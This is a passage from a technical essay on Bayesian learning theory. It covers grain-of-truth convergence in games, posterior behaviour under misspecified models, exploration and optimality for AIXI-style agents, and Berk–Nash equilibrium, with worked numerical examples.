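The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in, for whom a grain of truth isn't enough. In its example of matching pennies, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 2 wins a third of the rounds and could win all of them. It never tries tails, because its prior gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that doing so would lead to zero reward forever. Leike and colleagues get convergence by replacing optimal play with Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one model at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if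 it were true.

Kalai and Lehrer originally asked about ordinary Bayesian players who do know the game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, say that the earlier paper neither stated nor proved a solution to this problem fully correctly. They supply a solution and show that Bayesian players with beliefs over the oracle class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any known, computable repeated game.

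These theorems show that players can have consistent beliefs about each other over a very large class, but they don't provide a way to compute those beliefs. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so we can approximate them as closely as we like, but as with Solomonoff's predictions, we never know how close we are. The construction also has all the players consult the same oracle, so it doesn't cover players who each stop at their own approximation.

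### An agent inside the world it models

When a player models an opponent that is modelling it, the player is indirectly modelling itself. This raises the question of whether an agent could have a complete model of a world that it is part of.

The main obstacle is running the model, not storing it, since a standard construction lets a program contain its own source code. *Reflective Oracles* points out that programs can't predict each other by simulation if the simulations form a cycle. If program A predicts program B by running it, and B predicts A by running it, neither ever finishes.

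Putnam's recipe can be built as a machine. A box has a lamp on top and a copy of the agent's program inside. The box calculates the agent's probability that the lamp will light, and lights it if that probability is below 1/2. If the agent's probability is 0.3, the lamp lights, and if it is 0.7, the lamp stays dark. Even the full wiring diagram doesn't help the agent, because to use it the agent would need to know its own prediction before making it. Someone else with the same diagram, whose program isn't in the box, could predict the lamp perfectly.

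With a reflective oracle, a box in the oracle's class would have to get the agent's probability through the oracle. When that probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle can answer at random, so the lamp lights half the time and the prediction is correct. This doesn't work if the box can read the agent's number directly and compare it with 1/2.

An agent can still predict itself in many ordinary cases. If it always presses the same button, a very simple model describes its behavior. But in general it can't have a computable model class that covers every computable world, including those that respond to its predictions. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but a world that contains the agent is at least as complex as the agent. One response, infra-Bayesianism, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

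Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, keep complete models and use reflective oracles to make them consistent. Their agents have beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agent, and predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's choice is therefore evidence about what similar agents will do. If two identical copies play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to do whatever it does, so both cooperate, whereas the standard game-theoretic solution is for both to defect. When such agents have a grain of truth, they converge to a state where each one's behaviour is close to the best reply to its beliefs, including its beliefs about itself.

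## Theorems on learning when the true environment is left out

By Putnam's argument, every computable prior leaves out some computable environments, and the model classes people use in practice leave out far more. The regret bound still holds when the true environment is left out, but the agent can become certain of something false, and with some model classes learning makes its predictions worse.

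### Where the weight goes

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution $P_0$ that none of the agent's models matches. By Bayes' rule, each observation $x$ multiplies the odds of model $A$ against model $B$ by $P_A(x)/P_B(x)$. After $n$ observations,

$$\log\frac{w_n(A)}{w_n(B)} = \log\frac{w_0(A)}{w_0(B)} + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_A(x_t)}{P_B(x_t)}.$$

By the law of large numbers, the average of the terms in the sum converges to their expected value under $P_0$, which is a difference of two KL divergences:

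$$\mathbb{E}_0\left[\log\frac{P_A}{P_B}\right] = \mathbb{E}_0\left[\log\frac{P_0}{P_B}\right] - \mathbb{E}_0\left[\log\frac{P_0}{P_A}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_B) - \mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_A).$$

The log odds therefore drift towards the model with the smaller divergence from the truth, at a rate equal to the difference between the two divergences. The prior odds contribute only a constant, which the growing sum eventually outweighs. If a finite class has a single closest model, that model's posterior weight tends to 1. When the truth is in the class, its divergence is zero, so ordinary convergence to the truth is a special case.

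Robert Berk studied this behaviour in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version for very large model classes in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006). The argument for a finite class needs the average log ratio to converge, which can happen even when the observations are not independent, as with the alternating coin. If the agent's actions affect what it observes, the closest model can change with its actions. Berk–Nash equilibrium describes this situation.

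### A coin that is neither of the two candidates

A coin lands heads with probability 0.6. An agent believes that the probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, and gives each a weight of 1/2. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and every tail divides them by four. Log odds and loss are measured here in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Each flip moves the log odds by $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats, and the average movement is $0.6 \times 1.386 - 0.4 \times 1.386 = 0.277$ nats a flip towards 0.8. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the odds in favour of 0.8 are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one.

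The extra loss in this table is the KL divergence from the true coin.

| Predictor | Probability of heads | Extra loss per flip, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.2 model | 0.2 | 0.382 |
| The 0.8 model | 0.8 | 0.105 |
| Equal weights, never updated | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Weights of 1/3 and 2/3, never updated | 0.6 | 0 |

The difference between the first two rows is the drift of 0.277. The third row is the agent's prediction before the first flip, which is better than the one it finally settles on. The agent's expected extra loss is already 0.020 nats on the first flip, and it rises to 0.074 on the second and 0.082 on the third. Over a thousand flips, the agent loses about 85 nats more than if it had ignored the data.

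None of this contradicts the regret bound. The agent's total regret against the 0.8 model never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The predictor that beats the agent by 85 nats is a fixed mixture of the two models, and the agent has no model that makes those predictions. Its weights express uncertainty about which of two coins produced all the flips. Always predicting 0.5 would fit a third model, in which somebody picks one of the two coins at random before each flip. If the agent had given that model a prior weight of 1/1000, its posterior weight would typically have exceeded that of the 0.8 model after about 75 flips.

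A class of models is *convex* if every mixture of its members is also a member. For predicting independent coin flips, the class of all biases from 0.2 to 0.8 is convex, but the class containing only 0.2 and 0.8 is not. In a convex class, every fixed mixture is itself one of the models, so none can be closer to the truth than the closest model. A learner that settles on the closest model therefore predicts at least as well as one that keeps a fixed mixture.

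In a class that isn't convex, the agent may have to give up a good mixture and settle on a worse single model. Whether this makes its predictions worse depends on the true environment. If the coin's true bias were 0.9, the two-model agent would still be misspecified, but 0.8 would be the best prediction any mixture of its models could make. Learning would reduce its extra loss from 0.368 nats per flip to 0.037.

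### When two models are equally close

If the true bias is 0.5, both models have a divergence of 0.223 nats. Each flip moves the log odds up or down by 1.386 with equal probability, so they follow a random walk with no drift. The agent is more than 99% sure of one model whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ by four or more. After 10,000 flips, the chance of a smaller difference is about 2.4%. A typical difference by then is around 100, which corresponds to odds of about $10^{60}$ to one.

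Before it sees any data, the agent correctly predicts 0.5. With probability one, the walk then returns to zero infinitely often and passes every bound on both sides, so the agent becomes almost certain of 0.8, later almost certain of 0.2, and so on forever. The average wait for a return to zero is infinite, so the agent can remain almost certain of a wrong value for a very long time.

Kleijn and van der Vaart extend their theorem to ties like this one. The weight still gathers near the set of closest models, but the theorem doesn't determine how the agent divides the weight among those models. A near-tie can look like a tie for a while. With a true bias of 0.51, the drift is 0.028 nats a flip, and the accumulated drift takes about 2,500 flips to match the typical size of the random swings. Until then, the agent can easily be almost certain of the model that is further from the truth.

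### Closest for what purpose?

The posterior measures closeness by log loss because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, but an agent may have a different goal, such as guessing as many flips correctly as possible. Suppose that the true bias is again 0.6 and that the agent's two models are now 0.45 and 0.99. The 0.99 model gives each tail a probability of only 0.01, which is a log loss of 4.6 nats, and its divergence is 1.175 nats, compared with 0.045 for the 0.45 model. If the agent began with equal weights, the odds in favour of 0.45 are already about 80,000 to one after six heads and four tails. The agent settles on 0.45 and guesses tails every time, so it is right on 40% of flips, whereas it would have been right on 60% if it had used the 0.99 model and guessed heads.

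Minimizing log loss over a false class can also give the agent exactly what it wants. A statistician might want to learn how the average of one quantity depends on another, and assume that the errors around that average follow a bell curve. If the bell curve has a fixed width, log loss is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. The average minimizes expected squared error whatever the distribution of the errors, so the closest model has the right averages. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who makes the bell-curve assumption can still learn the correct relationship when the errors have another distribution. But the agent could be badly wrong about how often large errors occur, so a posterior that is good enough for estimating the average may be useless for insuring against extremes.

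### Infinitely many models

The law of large numbers guarantees that any given distant model eventually loses its weight to a closer one. With infinitely many distant models this isn't enough, because some of them may always be doing unusually well by luck. Kleijn and van der Vaart therefore need more than independent draws and a closest model at a finite divergence. Their two main conditions are these:

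- The prior must give enough weight to models whose divergence is close to the minimum. This corresponds to Schwartz's condition for a true model, with the closest model in place of the truth.
- The class must not be too complex. A limited number of convex sets, each clearly worse than the closest model, must be enough to cover the models at any given distance from it. The permitted number grows with the amount of data.

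*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives a shorter proof that makes the role of the convex sets clearer. Suppose every model in a set is further from the truth than the closest model by at least some fixed amount. The set's total weight changes as if the set were a single model whose next prediction is the mixture of its members' predictions under their current weights. If the set is convex, this mixture belongs to it and is therefore also further from the truth by at least that amount. This holds at every step, so the set's weight shrinks exponentially. If there are only a few such sets, or their number grows slowly enough with the data, their combined weight also goes to zero.

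The argument fails for a set that isn't convex, because the mixture can predict better than any of its members. If the true bias is 0.5, for example, an equal mixture of the 0.2 and 0.8 models gives heads the correct probability, though both models are poor. Ramamoorthi and colleagues also construct examples in which the prior gives weight to models arbitrarily close to the minimum divergence, yet the posterior fails to concentrate on the closest model. Some further restriction is therefore necessary, but it need not be Kleijn and van der Vaart's. De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, state a sufficient condition in terms of the prior.

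### A good classifier that never wins

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a case in which the posterior keeps favoring models that fit the data by luck. In their classification task, the agent sees a list of features and guesses a label, 0 or 1. A classifier is a rule that turns features into a guess. It doesn't assign probabilities, so the agent can't use it in Bayes' rule directly. To get probabilities, Grünwald and Langford use a standard conversion, which assumes that the best classifier errs with the same unknown probability on every example. The agent has a prior over classifiers and another over this error rate.

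In the construction, each classifier outputs the value of one feature. Suppose, for example, that a fair coin determines the label and that one good feature matches the label on 80% of examples. There are also infinitely many bad features. They all match the label on the 40% of examples that are easy, and each is an independent fair coin toss on the 60% that are hard. The good classifier is therefore wrong 20% of the time, and every bad classifier is wrong 30% of the time.

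After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, the chance that any particular bad classifier has made no mistakes is about $2^{-600}$. But there are infinitely many bad classifiers, and one somewhere near the $2^{600}$th place in the list will have made none. The $k$th classifier has a prior weight not far below $1/k$, so this lucky classifier has a penalty of about 600 bits from its prior and almost none from the labels. The good classifier has made about 200 errors, and even with the best-fitting error rate its penalty is 0.722 bits per example, or 722 bits in all. The lucky classifier's total penalty is therefore about 120 bits smaller.

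The leading classifier is wrong on 30% of new examples, so it eventually loses its lead. By then, another classifier further down the list has a perfect record on the longer sequence. If the good classifier has error rate $\mu$ and the bad ones have error rate $\mu'$, the argument works whenever $\mu \le \mu' < H(\mu)/2$, where $H(\mu) = -\mu\log_2\mu - (1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu)$ is the good classifier's average log loss in bits per example. Grünwald and Langford prove that, for all large $m$, a Bayesian agent given $m$ examples does essentially no better than the bad classifiers with probability at least $1 - 3e^{-2\sqrt{m}}$. The gap between $\mu$ and $\mu'$ can be as large as about 0.16, when $\mu$ is 0.2 and $\mu'$ is close to 0.36.

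A larger prior for the good classifier does not help. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 makes each rival's weight fifty times smaller, a penalty of under 6 bits, while the rival's lead grows in proportion to the amount of data. This case differs from Freedman's and Diaconis's examples, in which the truth had prior probability zero. Here the closest model's classifier can have any prior weight below 1, and the posterior would converge to that model if it were true.

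The model is false because it assumes that errors are equally likely on every example. In fact, the features of an easy example together determine its label, since all the bad features agree. The good classifier ignores the information in this agreement, but the false assumption about the error rate is enough to cause the failure even when there is no such information to ignore. Grünwald and Langford show this by applying the same proof to a variant in which the good classifier errs only on hard examples and no other way of using the features would do better.

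The construction is artificial in several ways. The lucky classifier after 1,000 examples is around the $2^{600}$th on the list, so the agent needs an unrealistically large number of independent features. With only a million bad classifiers, usually none would still have a perfect record after about 35 examples, and the agent would eventually favor the good classifier. If the prior weights fall off like $1/k^d$, the argument requires $\mu'$ to be below $H(\mu)/2d$, which leaves a smaller gap and works only when the good classifier is very accurate. Grünwald and Langford concede that statisticians mostly use their conversion for classifiers with real-valued outputs, and call this "a weak point in our analysis". For decision trees, a common type of classifier with two outputs, the usual practice is to allow a different error rate in each branch, which avoids the problem but makes the class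 much larger.

They proved that giving the closest model plenty of prior weight does not, in general, guarantee convergence to it. They didn't show how often this failure happens in practice. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen later found a related failure in simulations of ordinary regression and proposed a weaker form of updating as a remedy.

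The data in the classification example are sufficient to find the good classifier. Grünwald and Langford prove that another method succeeds, which minimises

$$\text{error rate so far} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/w) + \ln m}{2m}},$$

where $w$ is the classifier's prior weight. In the example with 1,000 examples, a good classifier with a prior of 1/2 scores about 0.26 and the lucky one scores 0.46. The method works because its penalty for a low prior is large enough to outweigh luck when the agent is judging by errors.

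Another natural repair would be to make the class convex, so that the posterior would converge to the closest mixture. But Grünwald and Langford point out that this mixture may make more classification errors than the best single classifier. In the original class, the model closest by log loss always contains the classifier with the fewest errors, if that classifier is better than chance.

### Can an observer tell?

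Anyone watching the two-model coin agent could tell that its model is false by counting tails. Once the agent is sure that the probability of heads is 0.8, it expects about 20 tails in every hundred flips, give or take 4, but it gets about 40. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check, because it only compares the models with one another. It is much harder to tell from someone's beliefs whether they follow Bayes' rule.

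Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, gives an example with two possible states of the world, high and low. Everyone in a large group starts by giving "high" a probability of 0.5 and then receives some private evidence. A quarter of them move to 0.8, and the rest become certain of "high". An agent that knows how likely each piece of evidence is can't expect its probability to rise on average, so the average posterior of such a group should equal the prior. Here the average is 0.95 and everyone's probability rose, which looks like a clear violation of Bayes' rule.

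This does not violate Bayes' rule if the people had a false model of the evidence. Suppose they thought there was a 50% chance of receiving a third kind of evidence, which would have lowered their probability to 0.05. Their expected posterior was then half of 0.95 plus half of 0.05, which is 0.5, as the rule requires. The third kind of evidence never arrived. They still drew the correct conclusion from the evidence they received, even though their model of what they would receive was wrong.

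Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, states the general condition. Beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule under some model of the evidence if the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution, in which case it contains a "grain" of the average posterior. In the example, the other distribution gives "high" a probability of 0.05. (Molavi also gives a more complicated condition that is both necessary and sufficient.) When there are finitely many hypotheses and all have positive prior probability, such a mixture always exists, so any posteriors satisfy the condition. They can fail it only if someone comes to give weight to a hypothesis that had none in the prior.

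When the range of hypotheses is unbounded, beliefs can also violate Molavi's condition if the average posterior has heavier tails than the prior. Suppose an agent's prior probability for the number $k$ is $1/2^k$, and its average posterior is proportional to $1/k^2$. At $k = 20$ the average posterior is already more than a thousand times the prior, and the ratio keeps growing, so the prior can't contain any fixed positive fraction of the average posterior. An experimenter would have to measure beliefs about extremely unlikely values to notice the violation.

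The result is strong because Molavi's imaginary observer knows so much. In the 2021 paper, the observer sees everyone's beliefs about the state without error, and knows that everyone started with the same prior and updates in the same way. But the observer doesn't see how likely people thought each piece of evidence was. Restricting these beliefs about the evidence makes Bayes' rule testable again. Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv, for example, require people to give positive probability only to evidence that can actually occur. With two states, the prior must then lie between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless nobody's belief moves. The group in the example would fail this test, since its prior of 0.5 is below both posteriors, 0.8 and 1.

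An experimenter could instead ask people in advance what they expect to believe later. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, show when such a forecast and an updating rule can both come from the same false model. If the people in the example had forecast that they would end up at either 0.8 or 1, no model of the evidence could reconcile that forecast with a prior of 0.5. If they had forecast a fall to 0.05 half the time, the experimenter would have learned that they updated correctly but misjudged the evidence.

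Telling participants how the evidence arises doesn't remove the difficulty, because they may not believe it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models a person who is unsure whether their evidence comes from the experiment described to them. This person follows Bayes' rule, but over a larger set of models, so their answers can differ from those the experimenter calculates from the description. A mismatch with the calculated posterior is therefore evidence against the combination of Bayes' rule and the experimenter's model. To conclude that a participant didn't follow Bayes' rule, the experimenter needs separate evidence about which model the participant was using.

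## Theorems on agents whose actions decide what they observe

In the last section, the agent's beliefs had no effect on how the coins landed. But an agent that acts on its beliefs also selects its data. For example, a shop that never tries a higher price gets no sales figures for that price. Such an agent still updates by Bayes' rule, but even if its model class contains the truth, it can stay wrong forever about something that a single observation would settle.

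### What an agent learns on its own path

At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. The *value* of a policy in an environment is the future reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that if the prior has a grain of truth and the agent follows a fixed policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability one. The proof reduces the problem to predicting a sequence, since a fixed policy and an environment together generate a sequence of actions, observations and rewards. Because the prior has a grain of truth, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies, and the agent's predictions merge with the true probabilities. Values lie between 0 and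 1, so the error in the estimated value is at most the largest difference between the agent's probability for a future event and the true probability.

The theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows. Suppose the agent is in a room where staying gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and a one-way door leads out. The agent assigns probability 0.01 to a model in which the other side gives a reward of 1 at every step, and 0.99 to a model in which it gives 0. Going through the door has an expected reward of 0.01 per step, so the agent stays. Both models predict the 0.5 with certainty, so the probability of the first model is still 0.01 after a million steps. If the first model is true, the agent forgoes half of the available reward forever, even though it predicts every reward it receives perfectly.

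The agent might explore if it could come back. Let $\gamma$ be its discount factor, so a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. Trying the door once and returning if it is bad has a value of $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5\gamma$, which is more than 0.5 when $\gamma$ is above about 0.99. The agent therefore opens the door at $\gamma = 0.999$ but never at $\gamma = 0.9$. A Bayesian agent explores only as far as its prior and discount factor make exploring worthwhile.

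### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

A *Bayes-optimal* agent follows the policy with the highest value under its mixture. The value of a policy under the mixture is the average of its values under the models, weighted by the posterior. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains every computable environment, weighted as in Solomonoff's prior. (Like that prior, the class also includes environments that a program can only approximate from below.)

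For pure prediction, switching to a different universal machine costs a fixed number of bits at most. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no such guarantee carries over to AIXI's actions. They construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*:

1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$. In the forum discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant suggests always printing "I am stupid".
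2. Define a disaster environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, this environment behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. After the first deviation it pays 0 forever.
3. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and use the new mixture $\xi' = \frac{1}{2}\nu + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$.

Every computable environment keeps positive weight, because $\xi$ is still part of the mixture. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each keeps at least 1/200 of its previous weight.

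While the agent follows $\pi$, both $\nu$ and $\xi$ give each observation the same probability, so their weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.990 and 0.0099 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A deviation earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value under the mixture is at most about 0.0099. Following $\pi$ has the same value under both, so whenever that value is above 0.01, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one.

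This agent predicts almost as well as before, because by the regret bound it loses at most 7.6 bits more than $\xi$ on any data. But the change to its prior can still determine all its actions. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each mistake. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, the agent keeps following $\pi$ and averages a reward of 1/3 per step, while random guessing would average 1/2.

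The agent abandons $\pi$ only if it comes to expect almost no reward from following it. One could try to force this by giving the agent zero reward at every step, but a participant in the forum discussion points out that if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a rare accidental reward might be enough to keep the agent following $\pi$.

An obvious objection is that nobody would hold such a prior. Several participants in the discussion suspect that it requires a programming language designed for the purpose, and that an ordinary one such as C++ would be safe. Leike and Hutter agree that the prior is unnatural, but it is hard to find a formal rule that excludes it. One could require that the machine behind the prior and some reference machine can each simulate the other with short translating code. But with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs.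 For the reference machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the extra code mainly has to describe the reference machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and it needn't be long if the policy is simple. The requirement also doesn't specify which reference machine to use.

A second answer is that agents can fail to explore even without a dogmatic prior, as in the door example, where nothing about the prior is strange. Laurent Orseau had already proved that AIXI doesn't learn to act optimally in every computable environment. The reply is a good reason not to expect real agents to obey arbitrary dogmas. But it doesn't change the main point, which is that giving every computable environment some weight is enough for good prediction but not for good action.

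Leike and Hutter mention an important exception, the class of *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to any situation it has been in. If the agent also becomes more and more far-sighted over time, the Bayes-optimal policy learns to act optimally in these environments.

### Asymptotic optimality and the price of exploring

Pareto optimality is another standard for judging an agent's policy, and it doesn't depend on the agent's prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival that differs from it, Leike and Hutter build an environment where the rival does worse. It gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes the policy's choice at the point where the two diverge, and 0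 forever otherwise.

*Asymptotic optimality* is more demanding. It concerns the gap, at each step, between the value of the agent's policy and the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point on. The strong version requires this gap to go to zero with probability one in every environment in the class, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved impossible for the class of all computable environments. The weak version requires only the gap's average over time to go to zero in each environment.

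Lattimore's agent *BayesExp* achieves weak asymptotic optimality by adding bursts of exploration to Bayes-optimal behaviour. At each decision it calculates how much information about the environment it would expect to gain from the most informative policy. If this exceeds a threshold, it follows that policy for a while. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step. The threshold shrinks towards zero over time, so the agent eventually explores anything it can still learn about.

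Thompson sampling, which Leike and colleagues used for players in an unknown game, explores through its random draws from the posterior. The time between draws must be long enough to include nearly all the future reward that the agent currently values, since a plan that needs fifty steps to produce its reward is useless if the agent switches plans after ten. Leike proves that, under this condition, the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero in every environment in a countable class.

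In the room with the door, a Thompson sampler has a 1% chance on each draw of picking the good-door model and walking through. It learns nothing by staying, so the chance remains 1%. It has a 63% chance of leaving within 100 draws and is certain to leave eventually. BayesExp leaves as soon as its threshold falls below 0.08 bits, the expected information gain from opening the door. Under their own priors, both agents give up 0.5 per step for an expected 0.01.

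These agents are still asymptotically optimal if the door is bad. No agent can earn more than 0 behind a bad door, so an agent that earns 0 there has no gap. The Bayes-optimal agent, which stays in the room and earns 0.5 forever, also has no gap, so asymptotic optimality doesn't distinguish between them. For this reason, Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion. They add that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

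No policy can do well in both cases. If an agent eventually opens the door with probability $p$, its long-run expected shortfall per step is $0.5p$ when the door is bad and $0.5(1-p)$ when it is good, so at least one of these is 0.25 or more. Leike proves that if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, then under mild conditions on discounting, an asymptotically optimal agent's average shortfall per step, compared with the best policy, goes to zero.

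Participants in *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* disagree about what to do when some mistakes are permanent. One proposes a separate learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's choices and makes it try various actions until it has unlearned its bad prior. Another replies that no such phase could correct a prior that gives high probability to wonderful things happening if somebody blows up the sun. To be guaranteed to find the truth whatever its prior, an agent has to try everything eventually, including actions that would probably destroy it.

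The second participant also imagines an experiment that would decide between two theories of physics but destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable that theory is, so no minimum rate of exploration could be right for every prior. The door example supports this view. Forced exploration is a sensible safeguard when mistakes can be undone, but when they can't, it overrides the agent's judgement about which risks to take with a rule that ignores them. The agent also still needs a good prior.

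### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The agents above had the true environment in their model class. When the class doesn't include the true environment, the posterior still favours the closest model, but the agent's actions can affect which model is closest, and those actions depend on which model the agent believes.

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined *Berk–Nash equilibrium* in 2016 to describe where this loop can come to rest. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, state it for a single agent who faces the same decision repeatedly. Let $\sigma$ be the long-run frequencies of the agent's actions. They form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief $\mu$ over the models such that

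- every action with positive frequency in $\sigma$ is optimal for an agent with belief $\mu$, and
- $\mu$ gives weight only to models that minimise the average KL divergence from the truth, where the average weights each action by its frequency in $\sigma$.

The agent that never opens the door meets both conditions, because its two models fit the results of staying equally well. The older concept of *self-confirming equilibrium* also covers this case. It requires the agent's beliefs to be correct about whatever the agent observes but allows them to be wrong about untried actions. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent can also be wrong about what it observes, because its class may contain no model that fits.

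In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, which goes back to a 1991 paper by Yaw Nyarko, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, and there are no costs, so the low price earns much more. The seller assumes that average sales are $\alpha - \beta \times \text{price}$, with $\alpha$ between 33 and 40 and $\beta$ between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has $\alpha = 42$ and $\beta = 4$, both outside the seller's ranges.

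| | Revenue at price 2 | Revenue at price 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 68 | 20 |
| Seller's prediction after always charging 2 | 68 | 100 |
| Seller's prediction after always charging 10 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |
| Seller's prediction in equilibrium | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the seller always charges 2, the only permitted line that gives sales of 34 at that price has $\alpha = 40$ and $\beta = 3$. That line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, so the seller wants to switch. If the seller always charges 10, every permitted line that gives sales of 2 at that price predicts much more revenue from the low price, so the seller wants to switch back. So neither price can be an equilibrium by itself.

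In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 in one period out of 36. The best-fitting line then has $\alpha = 40$ and $\beta = 10/3$, which makes the two prices look equally good. Esponda and Pouzo show that if the seller considers only the current period's revenue, the frequencies of the two prices converge to this equilibrium with probability one. The seller never settles on one price, because the high price looks better when its past frequency is below 1 in 36 and the low price looks better when that frequency is above 1 in 36.

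On average the seller's revenue forecast is exactly right, since $\frac{35}{36}\times 68 + \frac{1}{36}\times 20 = 66.7$. But it is slightly too low at one price and more than three times the actual revenue at the other, so anyone who sorted the accounts by price could see that the model was wrong. Here the mistake costs the seller only about 2% of the revenue from always charging 2.

Other false models cannot be detected from the data. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker's average output is $(\text{ability} + \text{effort}) \times \theta$, where $\theta$ is an unknown return to effort. Suppose ability and $\theta$ are both 1, but the worker is certain that ability is 2. If effort $a$ costs $a^2/2$, the best effort equals $\theta$. A worker who starts with the correct belief that $\theta$ is 1 chooses an effort of 1 and expects to produce 3 on average, but produces 2. To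 explain the shortfall, the worker lowers the estimate of $\theta$ to about 2/3 and reduces effort. That lowers output and the estimate again, and the process settles at an effort of 0.618, where average output matches the worker's prediction.

At that point the model predicts average output perfectly, so nothing in the output data could reveal the mistake. Learning has made the worker worse off, with an average payoff of 1.43 instead of 1.5. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack described this kind of self-defeating learning in 2018.

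### When actions and beliefs converge

An equilibrium is only a possible limit of the agent's behavior, and further theorems are needed to determine whether the agent reaches it. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) studies agents with finitely many actions and outcomes, allowing a wide range of priors and any degree of patience. If such an agent eventually repeats one action forever, that action must be a *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibrium.

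The extra condition matters when several predictions about an action's results fit equally well. The agent's beliefs can then swing between them forever, as they did for the fair coin and the two equally close models. The agent won't keep taking an action that is optimal under only one of these predictions, so a uniform equilibrium requires the action to be optimal under each of them. Models that agree about the action's results count as making one prediction, so the agent in the room with the door can still stay there forever.

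An equilibrium is *uniformly strict* if its action is the only optimal one under every belief confined to the best-fitting models. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that every uniformly strict equilibrium is stable: an agent whose beliefs start close enough to such a belief will settle on the equilibrium with probability arbitrarily close to 1. An agent that thinks its actions don't affect the outcomes has some chance of reaching any given uniformly strict equilibrium, whatever its prior weights on the models. The same is true of a sufficiently patient agent that thinks the results of one action carry no information about the others. Without such an assumption, an agent may have no chance of reaching a uniformly strict equilibrium from some priors, even if it is the only equilibrium.

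In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii study when beliefs converge. The usual martingale argument behind Doob's theorem takes averages under the agent's own prior, so it doesn't help when that prior excludes the truth. They recover part of the argument with a stricter comparison of models. Model $A$ ranks above model $B$ for a given action if, for some positive power $q$, the average of $(P_B/P_A)^q$ under the true probabilities is below 1. As long as this holds, the odds of $B$ against $A$, raised to the power $q$, fall on average at every step.

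Suppose there are finitely many models, and the agent's choices vary smoothly with its beliefs near certainty. Then certainty in a model is stable if the model does better in this comparison than every rival for all the actions that an agent almost certain of it would take. It is unstable if some rival does better than the model for all those actions.

An example that Esponda and Pouzo take from this work shows that a tiny error can have a large effect. A person whose true ability is 0.2 wants to find out whether it is 0.2 or 0.6. They choose an effort $a$ and succeed with probability $0.31 + a \times \text{ability}$, but they believe the base rate is 0.30 instead of 0.31. They make some effort while they are unsure, and less and less as they approach certainty.

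| Effort | True chance of success | Predicted, if ability is 0.2 | Predicted, if ability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.314 | 0.304 | 0.312 |

At high effort the true ability (0.2) fits the evidence better, so the person becomes more confident in it. This confidence reduces their effort until the false ability (0.6) fits better, and the evidence moves them away from the truth again, so certainty in the true ability is unstable. Near certainty in the false ability, effort is also low and the false ability still fits better, so they can stay there, which makes that certainty stable.

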